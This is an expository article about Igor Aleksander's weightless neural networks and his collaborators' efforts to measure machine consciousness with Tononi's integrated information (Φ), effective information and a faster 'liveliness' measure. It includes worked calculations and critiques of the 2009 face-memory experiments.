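# Igor Aleksander on integrated information and the measurement of machine consciousness

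## Aleksander's neural state machines and Tononi's measure of integration

Research on machine consciousness aims to clarify what it is for a person, an animal or an artefact to be conscious, and to find out whether an information-processing machine could be. Several projects in the field grew out of a 2001 workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The 21 neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists there could not agree on a definition of consciousness but, as Aleksander recounts in *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines* (2007), they agreed that no known law of nature forbids subjective feelings in a machine.

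Igor Aleksander, an emeritus professor of neural systems engineering at Imperial College London, holds that a machine could be conscious if its neural network learns internal states that reflect the form of the world around it. Applying this view requires a way to tell, from measurements inside a machine, whether it qualifies. From 2009, Aleksander and several colleagues looked for part of the answer in integrated information theory (IIT), which papers of the period often call the information integration theory. Giulio Tononi, a consciousness researcher at the University of Wisconsin, developed the theory. He identifies consciousness with integrated information, a quantity that an investigator can in principle calculate for any network.

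### Neural state machines

A state machine is a device whose next state depends on its present state and input. In *From Turing to Conscious Machines*, Aleksander (2022) describes a neural state machine as a network in which each neuron takes some inputs from outside and others from the outputs of other neurons. The network's state is the pattern of signals on all the outputs at one moment. Because the outputs feed back into the network, a pattern can persist after the input that caused it has gone, and one pattern can lead to another. Aleksander calls the learned states and the links between them the state structure. He treats this structure as the machine's equivalent of a mind, and thought as movement along the links.

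Most artificial neurons multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and fire if the total passes a threshold. Aleksander's networks use weightless neurons, which look up their output in a table instead. During training the neuron stores each input pattern of 0s and 1s with the output, 0 or 1, that the trainer wants for it. The design came from ordinary computer memory and was sold commercially before anyone connected it with consciousness. Aleksander, De Gregorio and colleagues (2009) report in *A brief introduction to Weightless Neural Systems* that British police bought an early weightless system, the WiSARD, to recognise faces and process fingerprints.

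When a new pattern arrives, the neuron compares it with the stored ones by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of bits differ, and gives the output of the nearest. Suppose a neuron with four inputs has stored the output 1 for 1111 and the output 0 for 0000. The pattern 1110 differs from 1111 in one position and from 0000 in three, so the output is 1. The pattern 1100 is equally far from both, so the neuron gives 0 or 1 at random. In *Learning State Prediction Using a Weightless Neural Explorer*, Aleksander and Morton (2014) specify that the output is also random when the nearest stored pattern is farther away than a limit chosen by the experimenter. If the trainer asks for 0 and later for 1 for the same pattern, the neuron drops the entry and its output for that pattern becomes random again.

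Iconic training turns a layer of such neurons into a memory for pictures. Each neuron is paired with one pixel of a black-and-white picture that has as many pixels as the layer has neurons. The trainer forces the layer's outputs to show the picture while setting each neuron's desired output to the value of its own pixel. Each neuron thereby stores a link between the fragment of the picture that reaches its inputs and the pixel it has to produce. After training, a layer that shows the picture reproduces it at each step. Because the neurons tolerate small differences, incomplete or noisy versions tend to develop into the full picture, which makes it an attractor, a state into which the network settles from many starting points. Aleksander and Gamez (2009), who trained networks on famous faces in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, call a stable state that matches a training picture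 an experience state. Such a state need not look like a picture, since any consistent mapping from the data to the neurons will do, even an arbitrary one, as Gamez (2014) notes in *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*.

The same method can store sequences. Aleksander and Morton (2009), in *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, trained a network of 144 by 144 neurons on scenes modelled on Betty, a crow at Oxford that made a tool to pull a food canister out of a jar. Each neuron had 288 inputs, half from the input picture and half from the network's own state. An opening picture set off an internal sequence that represented the action to come, while a picture of the situation after the action set off a sequence for doing nothing. Aleksander and Morton called this behaviour only "quasi-phenomenal", because the network's states showed the crow as a spectator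 would see it.

They proposed getting from there to a first-person view by tying the stored patterns to muscle signals. If the eye moves from a nose to an ear, the ear should register in a different group of neurons, displaced by as much as the eye has moved. This would keep the internal picture aligned with the world rather than with the eye. The mechanism is the core of what Aleksander calls depiction, an internal state that reflects the perceptual form of something in the world.

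### Five axioms, and why behaviour is not enough

Depiction is the first of five axioms that Aleksander and Barry Dunmall, a colleague at Imperial, published in 2003. The axioms concern an agent that is conscious of a world it can sense.

- Depiction: the agent can enter internal states that depict parts of that world.
- Imagination: it can enter states that recall parts of the world or make up new, similar ones.
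- Attention: it can select what to depict or imagine.
- Planning: it can control its imagined states in order to plan actions.
- Emotion: it can enter affective states that evaluate the results of planned actions.

Aleksander arrived at his five axioms by introspection. In *Models Consciousness* (2004), a set of lecture slides, he begins each axiom with a first-person report, such as the feeling of being in the middle of an "out there" world, and then looks for a mechanism that could support it. He proposed the five as necessary for consciousness, but added that a sufficient set might be very large and might vary with the investigator. On his terms, then, meeting all five would not prove that a machine is conscious.

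Every item on the list concerns internal states, which can't be determined from outward behaviour. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program, appeared to think by rearranging the words of the user's sentences. Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis designed more capable software that assigned sailors to jobs. A human normally needs conscious deliberation to do this work, yet Aleksander reports that Franklin explicitly did not claim to have explained sensation. Anyone judging such programs by their behaviour would have to credit them with whatever they can imitate.

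One objection to looking inside a machine for consciousness is that people judge one another, and their cats, to be conscious without examining their brains. In *From Turing to Conscious Machines* Aleksander answers that such judgments confer consciousness by convention but do not explain it. The convention works among living creatures, but it does not tell an engineer what to build or look for. This answer justifies looking inside the machine, but it does not guarantee that an inspector will recognise consciousness there. The inspector can find the machinery that Aleksander believes lies behind his own experience.

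The axioms also supply no quantity. They do not specify how tightly the neurons must be connected or which neurons belong to the conscious part of a machine. Aleksander and Morton later tested the importance of connections with a network that had to predict the next position of a black square in a toy world of 9 by 9 cells, given the square's present position and the network's own randomly chosen move. With all 81 internal connections per neuron, the predictions became perfect in the seventh run of ten steps. With 10, training took 37 runs and the predictions still contained some noise; with 5, learning collapsed. The result shows that this kind of learning needs connections, but the number of connections is a poor guide to how far the network works as a single whole, which is the quantity Tononi set out to define.

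### Differentiation and integration

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, starts from two features of experience. The first is differentiation, meaning that a person can have an immense number of different experiences, each of which excludes all the others. The second is integration, meaning that each experience is a single whole, so nobody can see the left half of a scene independently of the right half, or the colours apart from the shapes.

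A photodiode, a simple light sensor, illustrates differentiation. It faces a screen that switches on and off, next to a person who says "light" or "dark", and both can tell the two conditions apart. The photodiode has only two states, so entering one rules out a single alternative, which is 1 bit of information. The person who sees darkness has ruled out every frame of every film the screen might have shown. The amount of information depends on the number of alternatives, not on how complicated the scene is, so for the person a black screen is as informative as a busy street.

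Differentiation alone cannot be enough, as the example of a camera shows. A sensor chip with a million photodiodes has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, so entering one of them yields a million bits. But the photodiodes do not affect each other. If someone cut the chip into a million pieces, each piece would respond to light just as before. The million bits belong to a million separate devices, and only the person looking at the photograph brings them together. In a smaller example from Aleksander and Gamez, one part of a system registers red and another registers a cube. The system is aware of a red cube only if the two states are integrated; otherwise it is aware of redness and cubeness separately.

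### The 2008 measure, step by step

Tononi's 2004 measure described a network's capacity regardless of its state. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008), Balduzzi and Tononi replaced it with one that applies to the network's state at a particular moment. Aleksander's group used this "state-based Φ". It relies on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. For N equally likely outcomes, H is log₂ N, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.59 bits.

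1. List every state in which the system could have been one step earlier, and treat all of them as equally likely. This is the a priori repertoire. With n binary elements there are 2ⁿ states, and the entropy is n bits.
2. Put the system into each of these states in turn, let it run for one step, and note which of them lead to the state it is in now. The resulting probabilities form the a posteriori repertoire.
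3. Subtract the entropy of the a posteriori repertoire from that of the a priori repertoire. The difference is the effective information, the number of bits by which the present state reduces uncertainty about the earlier one.
4. Divide the system into parts. Work out an a posteriori repertoire for each part on its own, with all signals from the other parts replaced by random noise, and combine the results. The effective information across the partition is the relative entropy between the repertoire of the whole and this combined repertoire, that is, the number of bits that the whole specifies and the separate parts do not.
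5. Repeat the fourth step for every possible partition. Uneven cuts tend to give low values and cuts into many pieces high ones, so divide each value by a normalising factor: the entropy of the smallest part's a priori repertoire, multiplied by the number of other parts. The partition with the lowest normalised value is the minimum information partition, the division into parts that are as independent of each other as possible.
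6. Φ is the effective information across that partition, without the normalisation.

The undivided system also counts as a partition in the fifth step. Its value is the effective information from the third step, and its normalising factor is n bits. A large network has an enormous number of partitions, and Balduzzi and Tononi used only examples with about a dozen elements or fewer.

Two binary elements, A and B, are enough to illustrate the procedure. Each copies the other, so A's next output is B's present output and vice versa, and the pair is now in state 10. There were four possible earlier states, with an entropy of 2 bits. Only 01 leads to 10, so the a posteriori repertoire has an entropy of 0, and the effective information is 2 bits. If the pair is cut apart, A's present output depends entirely on B, which the cut has turned into noise, so A on its own gives no information about its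 earlier output. The same is true of B. The combined repertoire of the parts again contains all four states, each with probability 1/4, so all 2 bits are lost and Φ is 2.

Suppose instead that each element copies only itself. The pair is again in state 10, and the only earlier state that leads there is 10, so the effective information is 2 bits, as before. But when the cut separates the elements, A's output still determines A's earlier output, and B's still determines B's. The parts together specify everything the whole does, so Φ is 0, as it would be for a camera with two pixels.

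Calculating Φ for a larger system also shows which of its elements belong together. Balduzzi and Tononi call a set of elements a complex if its Φ is above zero and it does not lie inside a larger set with a higher Φ. According to IIT, consciousness belongs to complexes, so Φ is meant to locate consciousness as well as quantify it.

### What the measure offered Aleksander, and what it lacked

One of Balduzzi and Tononi's examples puts numbers on Aleksander's argument against relying on behaviour. A system of four elements counts in binary from 0000 to 1111 and starts again. In one version, the elements work out each number by interacting. In the other, each element runs through its own fixed list of outputs and ignores the other elements. Nobody could tell the two versions apart by watching them. Φ is 4 bits or 0.19 bits for the first version, depending on the number it has reached, and always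 zero for the second.

They also examined a Hopfield network, a standard type of memory network that settles into stored patterns, with eight elements and six attractors. Of its 256 possible states, the six attractors had the lowest Φ. In an attractor, all the elements reinforce the current pattern, each part by itself already rules out most of the alternatives, and the whole adds little. If this result carries over to Aleksander's weightless networks, Φ would be lowest in the states he regards as their experiences, because iconic training makes those states attractors. It may not carry over, since Hopfield networks have weighted, noisy elements and connections between every pair.

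Balduzzi and Tononi had also left learning and the environment for later work. They treated inputs from outside as noise and averaged over them, and neither version of their binary counter depicts anything. Tononi's group has since revised the theory, most recently in Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. Later versions have five axioms, which *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* lists as intrinsic existence, composition, information, integration and exclusion. These describe what any experience is like, so they differ from Aleksander and Dunmall's five axioms, which describe what an agent's internal states can do.

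In 2009, then, Aleksander had networks that learned about a world and no measure of their unity, while Tononi had a measure of unity that took no account of learning. Aleksander worked on bringing the two together with David Gamez, who had written his doctoral thesis on the analysis of conscious machines, with Helen Morton, a psychologist at Brunel University, and with Michael Beaton. Their joint works from 2009 to 2012 include:

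- 2009: Aleksander and Gamez, *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, the experiments on networks trained with faces.
- 2009: Gamez and Aleksander, *Taking a Mental Stance Towards Artificial Systems*, a companion paper on interpreting the internal states of such networks.
- 2009: Aleksander, Gamez and Morton, *Information or Logic in Modelling Conscious Systems*.
- 2011: Aleksander and Gamez, *Informational Theories of Consciousness*, a review from a 2010 conference.
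- 2011: Gamez and Aleksander, *Accuracy and Performance of the State-based Φ and Liveliness Measures of Information Integration*, which introduced a faster measure.
- 2012: Beaton and Aleksander, *World-related Integrated Information*.
- 2012: Aleksander and Morton, *Aristotle's Laptop*, the book that sets out their informational mind hypothesis.

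## The 2009 experiments on networks trained with faces

Aleksander and Gamez began with the first half of Tononi's idea, the amount of information in a network's state. They simulated a single layer of 98 by 98 (9,604) weightless neurons and trained it iconically on pictures of Albert Einstein, Nelson Mandela, Barack Obama and Nicolas Sarkozy. Each neuron received signals only from other neurons in the layer, and they varied how many it received and from where. They then set the layer to some other pattern, often random noise, and watched which state it settled into. Because the training pictures were faces, anyone could see at a glance whether the network had reached an experience state.

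### Counting from the first state to the last

Balduzzi and Tononi's effective information covers only the single step from the present state back to the previous one. Aleksander and Gamez instead asked how much the final stable state reveals about the layer's starting state, however many steps lay between. This suits feedback networks that settle into a few stable states. Aleksander and Gamez suggested that a similar approach could relate events at the brain's sensors to their appearance in consciousness, which the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet placed about half a second later.

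The calculation depends on one quantity, the fraction f of starting states that lead to a given final state. With N equally likely starting states, the entropy is log₂ N at first. Once the final state is known, only fN candidates remain, with an entropy of log₂(fN). The effective information is the difference:

log₂ N − log₂(fN) = −log₂ f

The information in a final state depends on f, the fraction of starting states that lead to it, and not on the size of the network. A final state reached from half of all starting states carries 1 bit, one reached from a quarter carries 2 bits, and one reached from a thousandth carries about 10. If t trained pictures attract equal shares of the starting states, f is 1/t and each picture carries log₂ t bits, which Aleksander and Gamez give as the maximum for a trained stable state.

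Their choice of interval strongly affects the numbers. A layer that started from noise passed through several intermediate patterns before it reached a face, so only a small minority of states lead to a face in one step. Counting only those would make f much smaller and the number of bits larger. Aleksander and Gamez expected a state-by-state calculation to give considerably higher values, so their results are not comparable with the bit counts that Balduzzi and Tononi published.

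### Random connections

In the first experiment each neuron received inputs from 32 others chosen at random. The layer consistently settled into one of the four faces. The layer has 2⁹⁶⁰⁴ possible starting states, with an entropy of 9,604 bits. If a quarter of them, 2⁹⁶⁰², lead to each face, the remaining entropy is 9,602 bits, and each face carries 9,604 − 9,602 = 2 bits of information.

Aleksander and Gamez assumed, without counting, that each face attracted a quarter of the starting states. They could not have run all 2⁹⁶⁰⁴ states, but a few hundred random ones would have given an estimate of the shares, and they report no such sample. If the faces attracted a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the starting states, they would carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. A rarely reached face can therefore carry more than log₂ t bits, because log₂ t limits only the average. The formula also depends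 on a given starting state always leading to the same face. Weightless neurons give random outputs for unfamiliar patterns, so a noisy start might lead to Obama in one run and Einstein in the next. The final face would then carry less than 2 bits of information about the start.

When each neuron had only six random connections, Obama and Sarkozy remained reasonably stable, but Einstein and Mandela merged into one confused image. If each face again had an equal share of the starting states, half of all starting states would lead to the merged image, which would therefore carry 1 bit. Obama and Sarkozy would still carry 2 bits each, so the average over all starting states would fall from 2 bits to 1.5.

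The pictures merged because of contradictions in the training. Sometimes a neuron receives the same inputs from two pictures but must output 1 for one picture and 0 for the other. These requirements cancel, and the neuron no longer helps to maintain either picture. Aleksander and Gamez did not calculate how often this happens, but a hypothetical example shows why the number of inputs matters. Suppose two pictures match on 70% of their pixels. The chance that six randomly chosen inputs all match is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, and in 30% of those cases the neuron's own pixel differs. About 340 of the 9,604 neurons would therefore have contradictory training. With 32 inputs, the chance that all match is about one in 90,000, and the expected number of such neurons is well below one. Einstein and Mandela were the most likely pair to merge because both pictures contained large areas of white.

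### Local connections and mixed-up faces

The next experiment kept a similar number of connections but changed their arrangement. Each neuron received inputs from all 25 positions in a 5 by 5 square and learned to output the pixel at the centre. When the layer started in one of the faces, it stayed there. It also recovered a face after the experimenters set 70% of its pixels arbitrarily.

From a completely random start, however, the layer settled into what Aleksander and Gamez call "nightmarish juxtapositions" of the training images, with parts of different faces side by side. In 30 random starts, they never saw the same final state twice. Neighbouring neurons share most of their inputs and tend to respond alike, so small regions form, each showing part of one face, and grow until they meet. Larger squares, up to 19 by 19, gave less fragmented images. The process was easier to follow in a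 simpler test with only two training pictures, one all black and one all white. Starting from noise, a layer with squares of 25 by 25 settled after 22 steps into regions with clear boundaries.

With more final states, fewer starting states lead to each one, so the local connections raised the effective information of the faces as well as that of the mixtures. Aleksander and Gamez could not calculate the amount because they had no easy way to count the stable states. Their 30 starts allow a rough estimate, which is not in their paper. If there were 150 equally likely final states, 30 random starts would all end differently less than 5% of the time. None of the 30 final states repeated, which suggests at least about 150 final states, or just over 7 bits each. If some final states were likelier than others, repeats would be more common, so the true number of states would have to be larger. The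 estimate assumes that the final state depended on the starting pattern and not on the neurons' random outputs.

On this estimate, the layer that produced jumbled faces generated more than three times as much information as the one that produced whole faces. The whole-face layer's ability to repair a damaged face barely affects the comparison. When 70% of the pixels are set at random, about half of those are still right by chance, so about 35% of the picture is wrong. Patterns this close to a given face make up fewer than one in 2⁶⁰⁰ of the layer's possible states. Nearly all the rest look like noise, so the measure depends almost entirely on what the network does with noise.

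### A cut, and an input from outside

Aleksander and Gamez then removed all direct connections between the top left and top right quarters of a randomly connected layer. When each neuron had 30 connections, they started the layer with a piece of the Obama picture surrounded by noise. The top right quarter lagged but eventually completed the face, because signals could still travel through the lower half. With eight connections per neuron, the layer failed to complete the face, although the final image showed no trace of the cut. They had expected integration to fail at such low connectivity even without a cut.

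Aleksander and Gamez judged the effective information to be about the same as in the first experiment, but generated over a longer time. Counting only from start to finish therefore misses changes in how the parts of a network communicate, as long as the same share of starting states reaches each face. The eight-connection layer also kept Einstein and Mandela separate, which Aleksander and Gamez attributed to a luckier set of random connections. They report no averages over different wirings, so the merger with six connections may be partly due to an unlucky set.

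The last experiments gave the layer something to look at. A second layer of 98 by 98 neurons served as a simple retina, and each neuron in the original, "dynamic" layer received three groups of inputs:

- 16 lines from randomly chosen neurons in the dynamic layer;
- 2 lines that both carried the matching pixel of the input picture;
- 16 lines that all carried a single control signal, shared by the whole network.

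Repeating a signal on several lines gives it more weight in the Hamming distance. A change in the control signal alters 16 of the 34 inputs, while a change in the pixel alters only 2.

Training had two stages. With the control signal at 0, the trainer taught the dynamic layer to respond to an all-white input with white and an all-black input with black, which was enough to make it copy any picture. The trainer then presented a face while the dynamic layer was in a random state, switched the control signal to 1 and applied the training twice. The first application taught the network the step from the random state to the face, and the second made the face stable. Repeating this several times from different random states made it easier for the network to switch between faces later.

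When the dynamic layer held Einstein's face and the input changed to Obama's, the layer switched to Obama's within six steps. When it started from noise and the input showed only part of Sarkozy's face, it completed the face, also within six steps. The two layers together have 19,208 neurons. Aleksander and Gamez assumed that a quarter of the input pictures lead to each face whatever the dynamic layer's initial state, which gives 2⁹⁶⁰² × 2⁹⁶⁰⁴ = 2¹⁹²⁰⁶ starting states per face. The result is again 19,208 − 19,206 = 2 bits, although the network is twice as large. This figure measures only the information about the starting state that can be obtained from the dynamic layer's final face. The input picture stayed the same throughout, so an observer who could also read the input layer would know that layer's starting state exactly.

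This behaviour required some adjustment of the connections and training times. If the stored faces were too stable, the network did not respond to new input; if they were too weak, it could not fill in what was missing. Aleksander and Gamez compare the filling-in to the brain, where many connections run from later stages of sensory processing back to earlier ones, so the brain's present state affects how it processes new input. But a network that reduces every input to one of four faces gains very little information about the world.

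### Why good recall lowers the measure

A memory works well when many starting states lead to the right stored pattern, but by the formula, each additional starting state that leads to a pattern reduces the information the pattern carries. A layer that ended in the Einstein pattern from every starting state would generate 0 bits. If each neuron only copied its own output, the layer would stay in its starting state. Each final state would then have exactly one starting state, so the effective information would be the full 9,604 bits, even though the layer had learned nothing.

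Learning can raise the measure too. Sixteen reliably stored faces would carry 4 bits each instead of 2, which fits Tononi's view that a conscious system has a large repertoire. But the number of bits is the same whether the extra final states are newly learned faces or jumbled ones. Aleksander and Gamez noted that only some of the states in the locally connected layer held information about the world they had trained it on, and they advised "some care" in treating integration as a measure of consciousness. They added that the jumbled states would be much less useful to a system with a task.

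Φ would solve the problem with the layer of self-copying neurons, because it is zero for any set of independent elements. But the conflict with recall remains, because the attractors had the lowest Φ in the eight-element Hopfield network that Balduzzi and Tononi examined in 2008. Their Φ was low because the network's parts were redundant, not because of the number of starting states that lead to each attractor.

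Disorder alone did not produce a high Φ either. The eight elements form four pairs, and in every attractor the two members of a pair have opposite outputs. In a state such as 11111111, both members of each pair have the same output, contrary to what their connections favor, and Φ is nearly as low as in the attractors. Φ is high in 01101001 and 10010110, which Balduzzi and Tononi call tense states. In these states the members of each pair still have opposite outputs, but the combination of pairs is as far as possible from any attractor. The jumbled faces are similar in that each region is in order but the whole is wrong. However, they were stable, while a Hopfield network quickly leaves its tense states, so this similarity is a poor guide to their Φ.

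A larger memory would probably have the same problem. Balduzzi and Tononi expected that a very large Hopfield network with many attractors might have a high Φ in some states, but that Φ would drop quickly as the network settled. To find a network that could sustain a high Φ, they used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It produced a network with eight similar elements and no attractors. Over 800 steps, the network's Φ ranged from 0.25 to 2.9 bits and was above 1.1 bits for 70% of the time, against about 0.3 bits for a Hopfield network near an attractor. Tononi's measure is thus higher for networks whose state keeps changing, whereas the experience states in the face experiments are those in which a network has settled.

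### Φ for the face networks

Aleksander and Gamez did not calculate Φ for any of these networks. Their software was still under development, and the calculation was infeasible for a layer of this size, since 9,604 neurons can be divided into just two groups in 2⁹⁶⁰³ − 1 ways. In what they called speculative remarks, they suggested that the randomly connected layer would probably form one complex, with smaller complexes of higher Φ inside it. They thought local connections would promote small complexes with high Φ, probably along the boundaries between regions. The input layer would supply data to the dynamic layer without belonging to its complexes of higher Φ.

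The remark about local connections is the least certain. Balduzzi and Tononi had examined a square grid of simple logic gates that interact only with their neighbours. The main complex was the entire grid, and its Φ in bits equalled the number of gates along one side. A grid the size of the face layer would have a Φ of 98 bits. Weightless neurons trained on faces follow different rules, but the example shows that local wiring alone does not break a network into small complexes.

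Aleksander and Gamez still thought that effective information could help in judging a system's potential for consciousness if the measure is based on the reconstruction of experience states. In their view, whether a system uses this potential depends on whether it contains a complex with high Φ that learning has connected to the outside world. Their experiments support a narrower use, which is checking whether a network has stored what it was taught. If a network stores all t pictures it was trained on and nothing else, the expected value is log₂ t bits. A lower average suggests that pictures have merged or attract very unequal shares of the starting states, and a higher one suggests that the network has final states it was not taught. The trainer can apply this check only by knowing what the network was supposed to learn.

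### The mental stance

In the companion paper, *Taking a Mental Stance Towards Artificial Systems*, Gamez and Aleksander propose describing a machine in terms of low-level mental states and using the description to guide its training. The name is similar to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Low-level mental states are simpler than beliefs and desires, and include recalling a face or registering a colour.

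With this approach, a trainer can describe the layer in a face network as "in the Obama state" instead of listing its 9,604 outputs. If the trainer sees that the layer confuses Einstein with Mandela, they can add connections or choose pictures that differ more. If it stays in the Einstein state while the input shows Obama, they can weaken the stored states. Measures of information would reveal what the trainer cannot see by inspection, such as whether the states for red and for a cube are integrated into one. Such descriptions can be useful even to an engineer who doubts that the layer experiences anything.

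The face experiments are an easy case for this method because Aleksander and Gamez chose training pictures that people recognise and a layout that preserves them. If a network stored the same faces in scrambled form, a trainer would need to know how pixels map to neurons to recognise the faces in its states. Each face would still carry 2 bits, because the calculation would be the same.

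## Liveliness: a faster measure of integration, and what it measures

Computing Φ was infeasible for networks as large as the face layer, so Gamez and Aleksander developed liveliness as a faster alternative. It is based on each connection's effect on the neuron that receives it.

### The cost of calculating Φ

Φ is slow to calculate because the investigator has to try every partition of the network. Three elements have only five partitions (all three together, any one apart from the other two, or all three separate), but the number soon becomes enormous as elements are added. To find the complexes, the investigator must also repeat the search for every subset of two or more elements.

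| Elements | Partitions of the whole network | Partitions of all subsets of two or more elements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 197 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 678,559 |
| 20 | 51,724,158,235,372 | 474,869,816,156,730 |

A computer that checked a million partitions per second would take about 15 years to analyze a network of 20 elements. Each check also takes longer in a larger network because there are more possible earlier states, with more than a million for 20 binary elements. Gamez puts the practical limit at about 20 elements.

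SpikeStream, Gamez's program for simulating and analysing neural networks, saves a little time by letting users skip any subset that contains a neuron with no connection to the others, since such a subset has a Φ of zero. By default the program also hides complexes with a Φ below 1, on the grounds that many networks contain large numbers of "meaningless" ones. Hiding them makes the results easier to read but has no basis in IIT, which attributes some consciousness to every complex.

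### An earlier attempt with a robot's network

Gamez had met the same problem in his doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008), which Aleksander examined. Gamez analysed a network of 17,544 simulated neurons that controlled the eye movements of a virtual robot. The network learned how eye movements changed its visual input. It could then run through possible movements internally and avoid looking at things that had a bad effect on a group of neurons labelled Emotion. Gamez wanted to predict which of the network's states would be conscious according to three theories, including Tononi's.

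Gamez used a measure that Tononi and Olaf Sporns had published in 2003, which cuts each subset into only two parts. The investigator feeds random noise into one part, calculates how much information about the noise reaches the other, does the same in the opposite direction and adds the results. The calculation uses the connection strengths, so it gives the same Φ whatever the network is doing. He estimated that even with only two-way cuts, a full analysis would take about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ years on his computers.

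Gamez and Richard Newcombe, a colleague at Essex, therefore grew complexes from single neurons. Their program added connected neurons to a starting neuron, kept them if Φ rose, removed them if it fell, and stopped when no addition raised Φ. It tried only some of the possible cuts. Gamez tested the method on six small examples that Tononi and Sporns had analysed in full. The method found the complex with the highest Φ for each neuron, but reported false complexes in three examples and missed a larger complex in another.

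In the robot's network, the complex with the highest Φ had 91 neurons, about half a percent of the network, and a Φ of 103. It contained all 25 neurons of a group called Inhibition, most of the Emotion group and a few neurons from five other groups. According to Tononi's theory, this complex was the conscious part of the network.

This result is uncertain because the program discarded any set that grew beyond a size limit. Some of the discarded sets had already reached a Φ of 129, so the true main complex may have been a different set. Trying only some of the cuts also tends to make Φ too high, since the program can miss the weakest cut.

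Another analysis in the thesis bears on what such a complex would be conscious of. Gamez fed noise into the group that received visual input and measured how much information about the noise reached each neuron in the rest of the network. Two groups that combined vision with movement came close to the maximum of 0.72 bits, while the Emotion and Inhibition groups had nothing above his threshold of 0.1 bits. The main complex included a few neurons from the visual groups, but most of the neurons identified as conscious using Φ carried no detectable information about what the robot saw.

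### How liveliness works

The idea of liveliness is much older than Φ. Aleksander introduced it in 1973 in work on the stability of random networks of logic elements, and averaged it over all the states of a network. The later version applies to one state at a time, as state-based Φ does. In the manual for SpikeStream, Gamez defines it in three steps:

1. The liveliness of a connection is the probability that it will influence the output of the receiving neuron at the next time step. If the neurons always respond to the same inputs in the same way, this is either 0 or 1.
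2. The liveliness of a neuron is the sum of the livelinesses of its incoming connections.
3. Neurons joined by lively connections form a cluster. If the cluster has n neurons with a total liveliness of λ, its own liveliness is λ × λ/n².

The divisor n² is the cluster's highest possible total, reached if every neuron had a lively connection from every neuron, including itself. The fraction λ/n² is therefore the density of lively connections, and multiplying it by λ gives higher values to clusters that are both large and dense.

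A neuron that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 illustrates the first step. If both inputs are 1, changing either one changes the output, so both connections are lively. If both are 0, changing only one leaves the output at 0, so neither connection is lively. The same wiring can therefore form a cluster in one state but not in another.

The calculation is fast because it involves no partitions. A program examines each connection once and then groups the neurons that lively connections join. The face layer with 32 inputs per neuron has 307,328 connections, few enough for a computer to process quickly.

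Liveliness resembles causal density, a measure that the neuroscientist Anil Seth and colleagues proposed in 2006. Causal density is the number of statistically significant causal interactions in a network divided by the number of possible ones. It also scales better than Φ, as Gamez noted in his thesis, but it depends on recordings of the network's activity and therefore on a comprehensive set of test data. An investigator needs only the network's present state and the neurons' lookup tables to calculate liveliness.

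### Liveliness and good memories

The definition gives an awkward result for the face networks. Suppose again that two training pictures differ on 30% of their pixels. About ten of a neuron's 32 random inputs then differ between the two pictures. When the layer shows one of the faces, changing a single input leaves the neuron's input pattern much closer to that face than to the other, so the neuron's output stays the same. Almost no connection is lively, so the liveliness of the experience state is close to zero.

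If the neuron has only six inputs, the same pictures differ on about two of them. Changing one input can then alter the neuron's output, or make it random by leaving the input pattern equally far from both stored patterns. The layer that failed to distinguish Einstein from Mandela would therefore have livelier connections than the one that distinguished all four faces. A network's tolerance for errors makes it a good memory, but it also makes the individual connections unimportant.

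The result depends on how far the neurons generalise, a setting that users of the SpikeStream analysis can change. If neurons respond only to exact matches, changing any input makes the output random, and every connection becomes lively. Comparing two networks therefore requires the same setting for both.

Φ was also low in the attractors of the small Hopfield network that Balduzzi and Tononi examined, so liveliness and Φ may both be low in attractors generally. If so, liveliness has the same drawback as Φ for anyone who looks for consciousness in a network's stable memories.

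### How closely the two measures agree

Gamez and Aleksander published their comparison of liveliness and state-based Φ in 2011. They found that liveliness was a reasonable approximation to state-based Φ for some network topologies (patterns of connections) and much faster to calculate for larger networks. SpikeStream includes some of the networks they used, each with 12 weightless neurons. A network of this size has about 27.6 million partitions across all its subsets, few enough for a computer to calculate Φ exactly.

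Two-neuron networks, which are small enough to work out by hand, show how much the measures can differ. In the first example below, each neuron copies the other. In the other two, each neuron receives its own output and the other's, and outputs 1 only if both are 1.

| Network | State | Liveliness | State-based Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron copies the other | 10 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Each gives 1 only if both are 1 | 11 | 4 | 0 bits |
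| Each gives 1 only if both are 1 | 00 | 0 | 0.42 bits |

In state 11, all four connections are lively, because switching off either neuron would change both outputs. But a neuron that is now at 1 must have been at 1 a step earlier, whatever the other one did. Each neuron's current state therefore determines its own previous state, so the whole adds no information and Φ is zero. In state 00, no connection is lively, because switching on one neuron would change nothing. But 00 rules out 11 as the earlier state, leaving three of the four possibilities, so Φ is log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits.

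The two measures disagree because liveliness counts the effects of single connections, while Φ compares the information the whole network carries about its past with the information its parts carry separately. Two inputs may have an effect only when they change together, and many lively connections may carry information that the parts already have. These examples are extreme, and larger networks may average out such effects. But "some topologies" is a serious restriction, because liveliness is most useful in networks where nobody can calculate Φ to check it. Agreement between the measures in networks of 12 neurons is weak evidence that they would agree in a network of 9,604.

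### Later versions of Φ and other approximations

The 2011 comparison also applies to a version of Φ that Tononi's group no longer uses. That version, Balduzzi and Tononi's, measures only the information that the present state gives about its causes. In IIT 3.0 and 4.0, Tononi and his colleagues redefined Φ in terms of cause-effect power, which includes a system's effects on its own future. Liveliness concerns the effect of a signal on the next output, so the redefinition might bring the two measures closer in this respect, though only a new comparison could show whether it does.

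Other researchers have proposed many substitutes for Φ. Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) classifies the possible measures by how they split the system into factors (5 options), which probability distributions they compare (12) and how they measure the difference between them (7), which gives 420 combinations. Only a handful have the few attractive properties Tegmark required, and some of those are identical. The paper also derives formulas for laboratory data that don't take excessive computing time.

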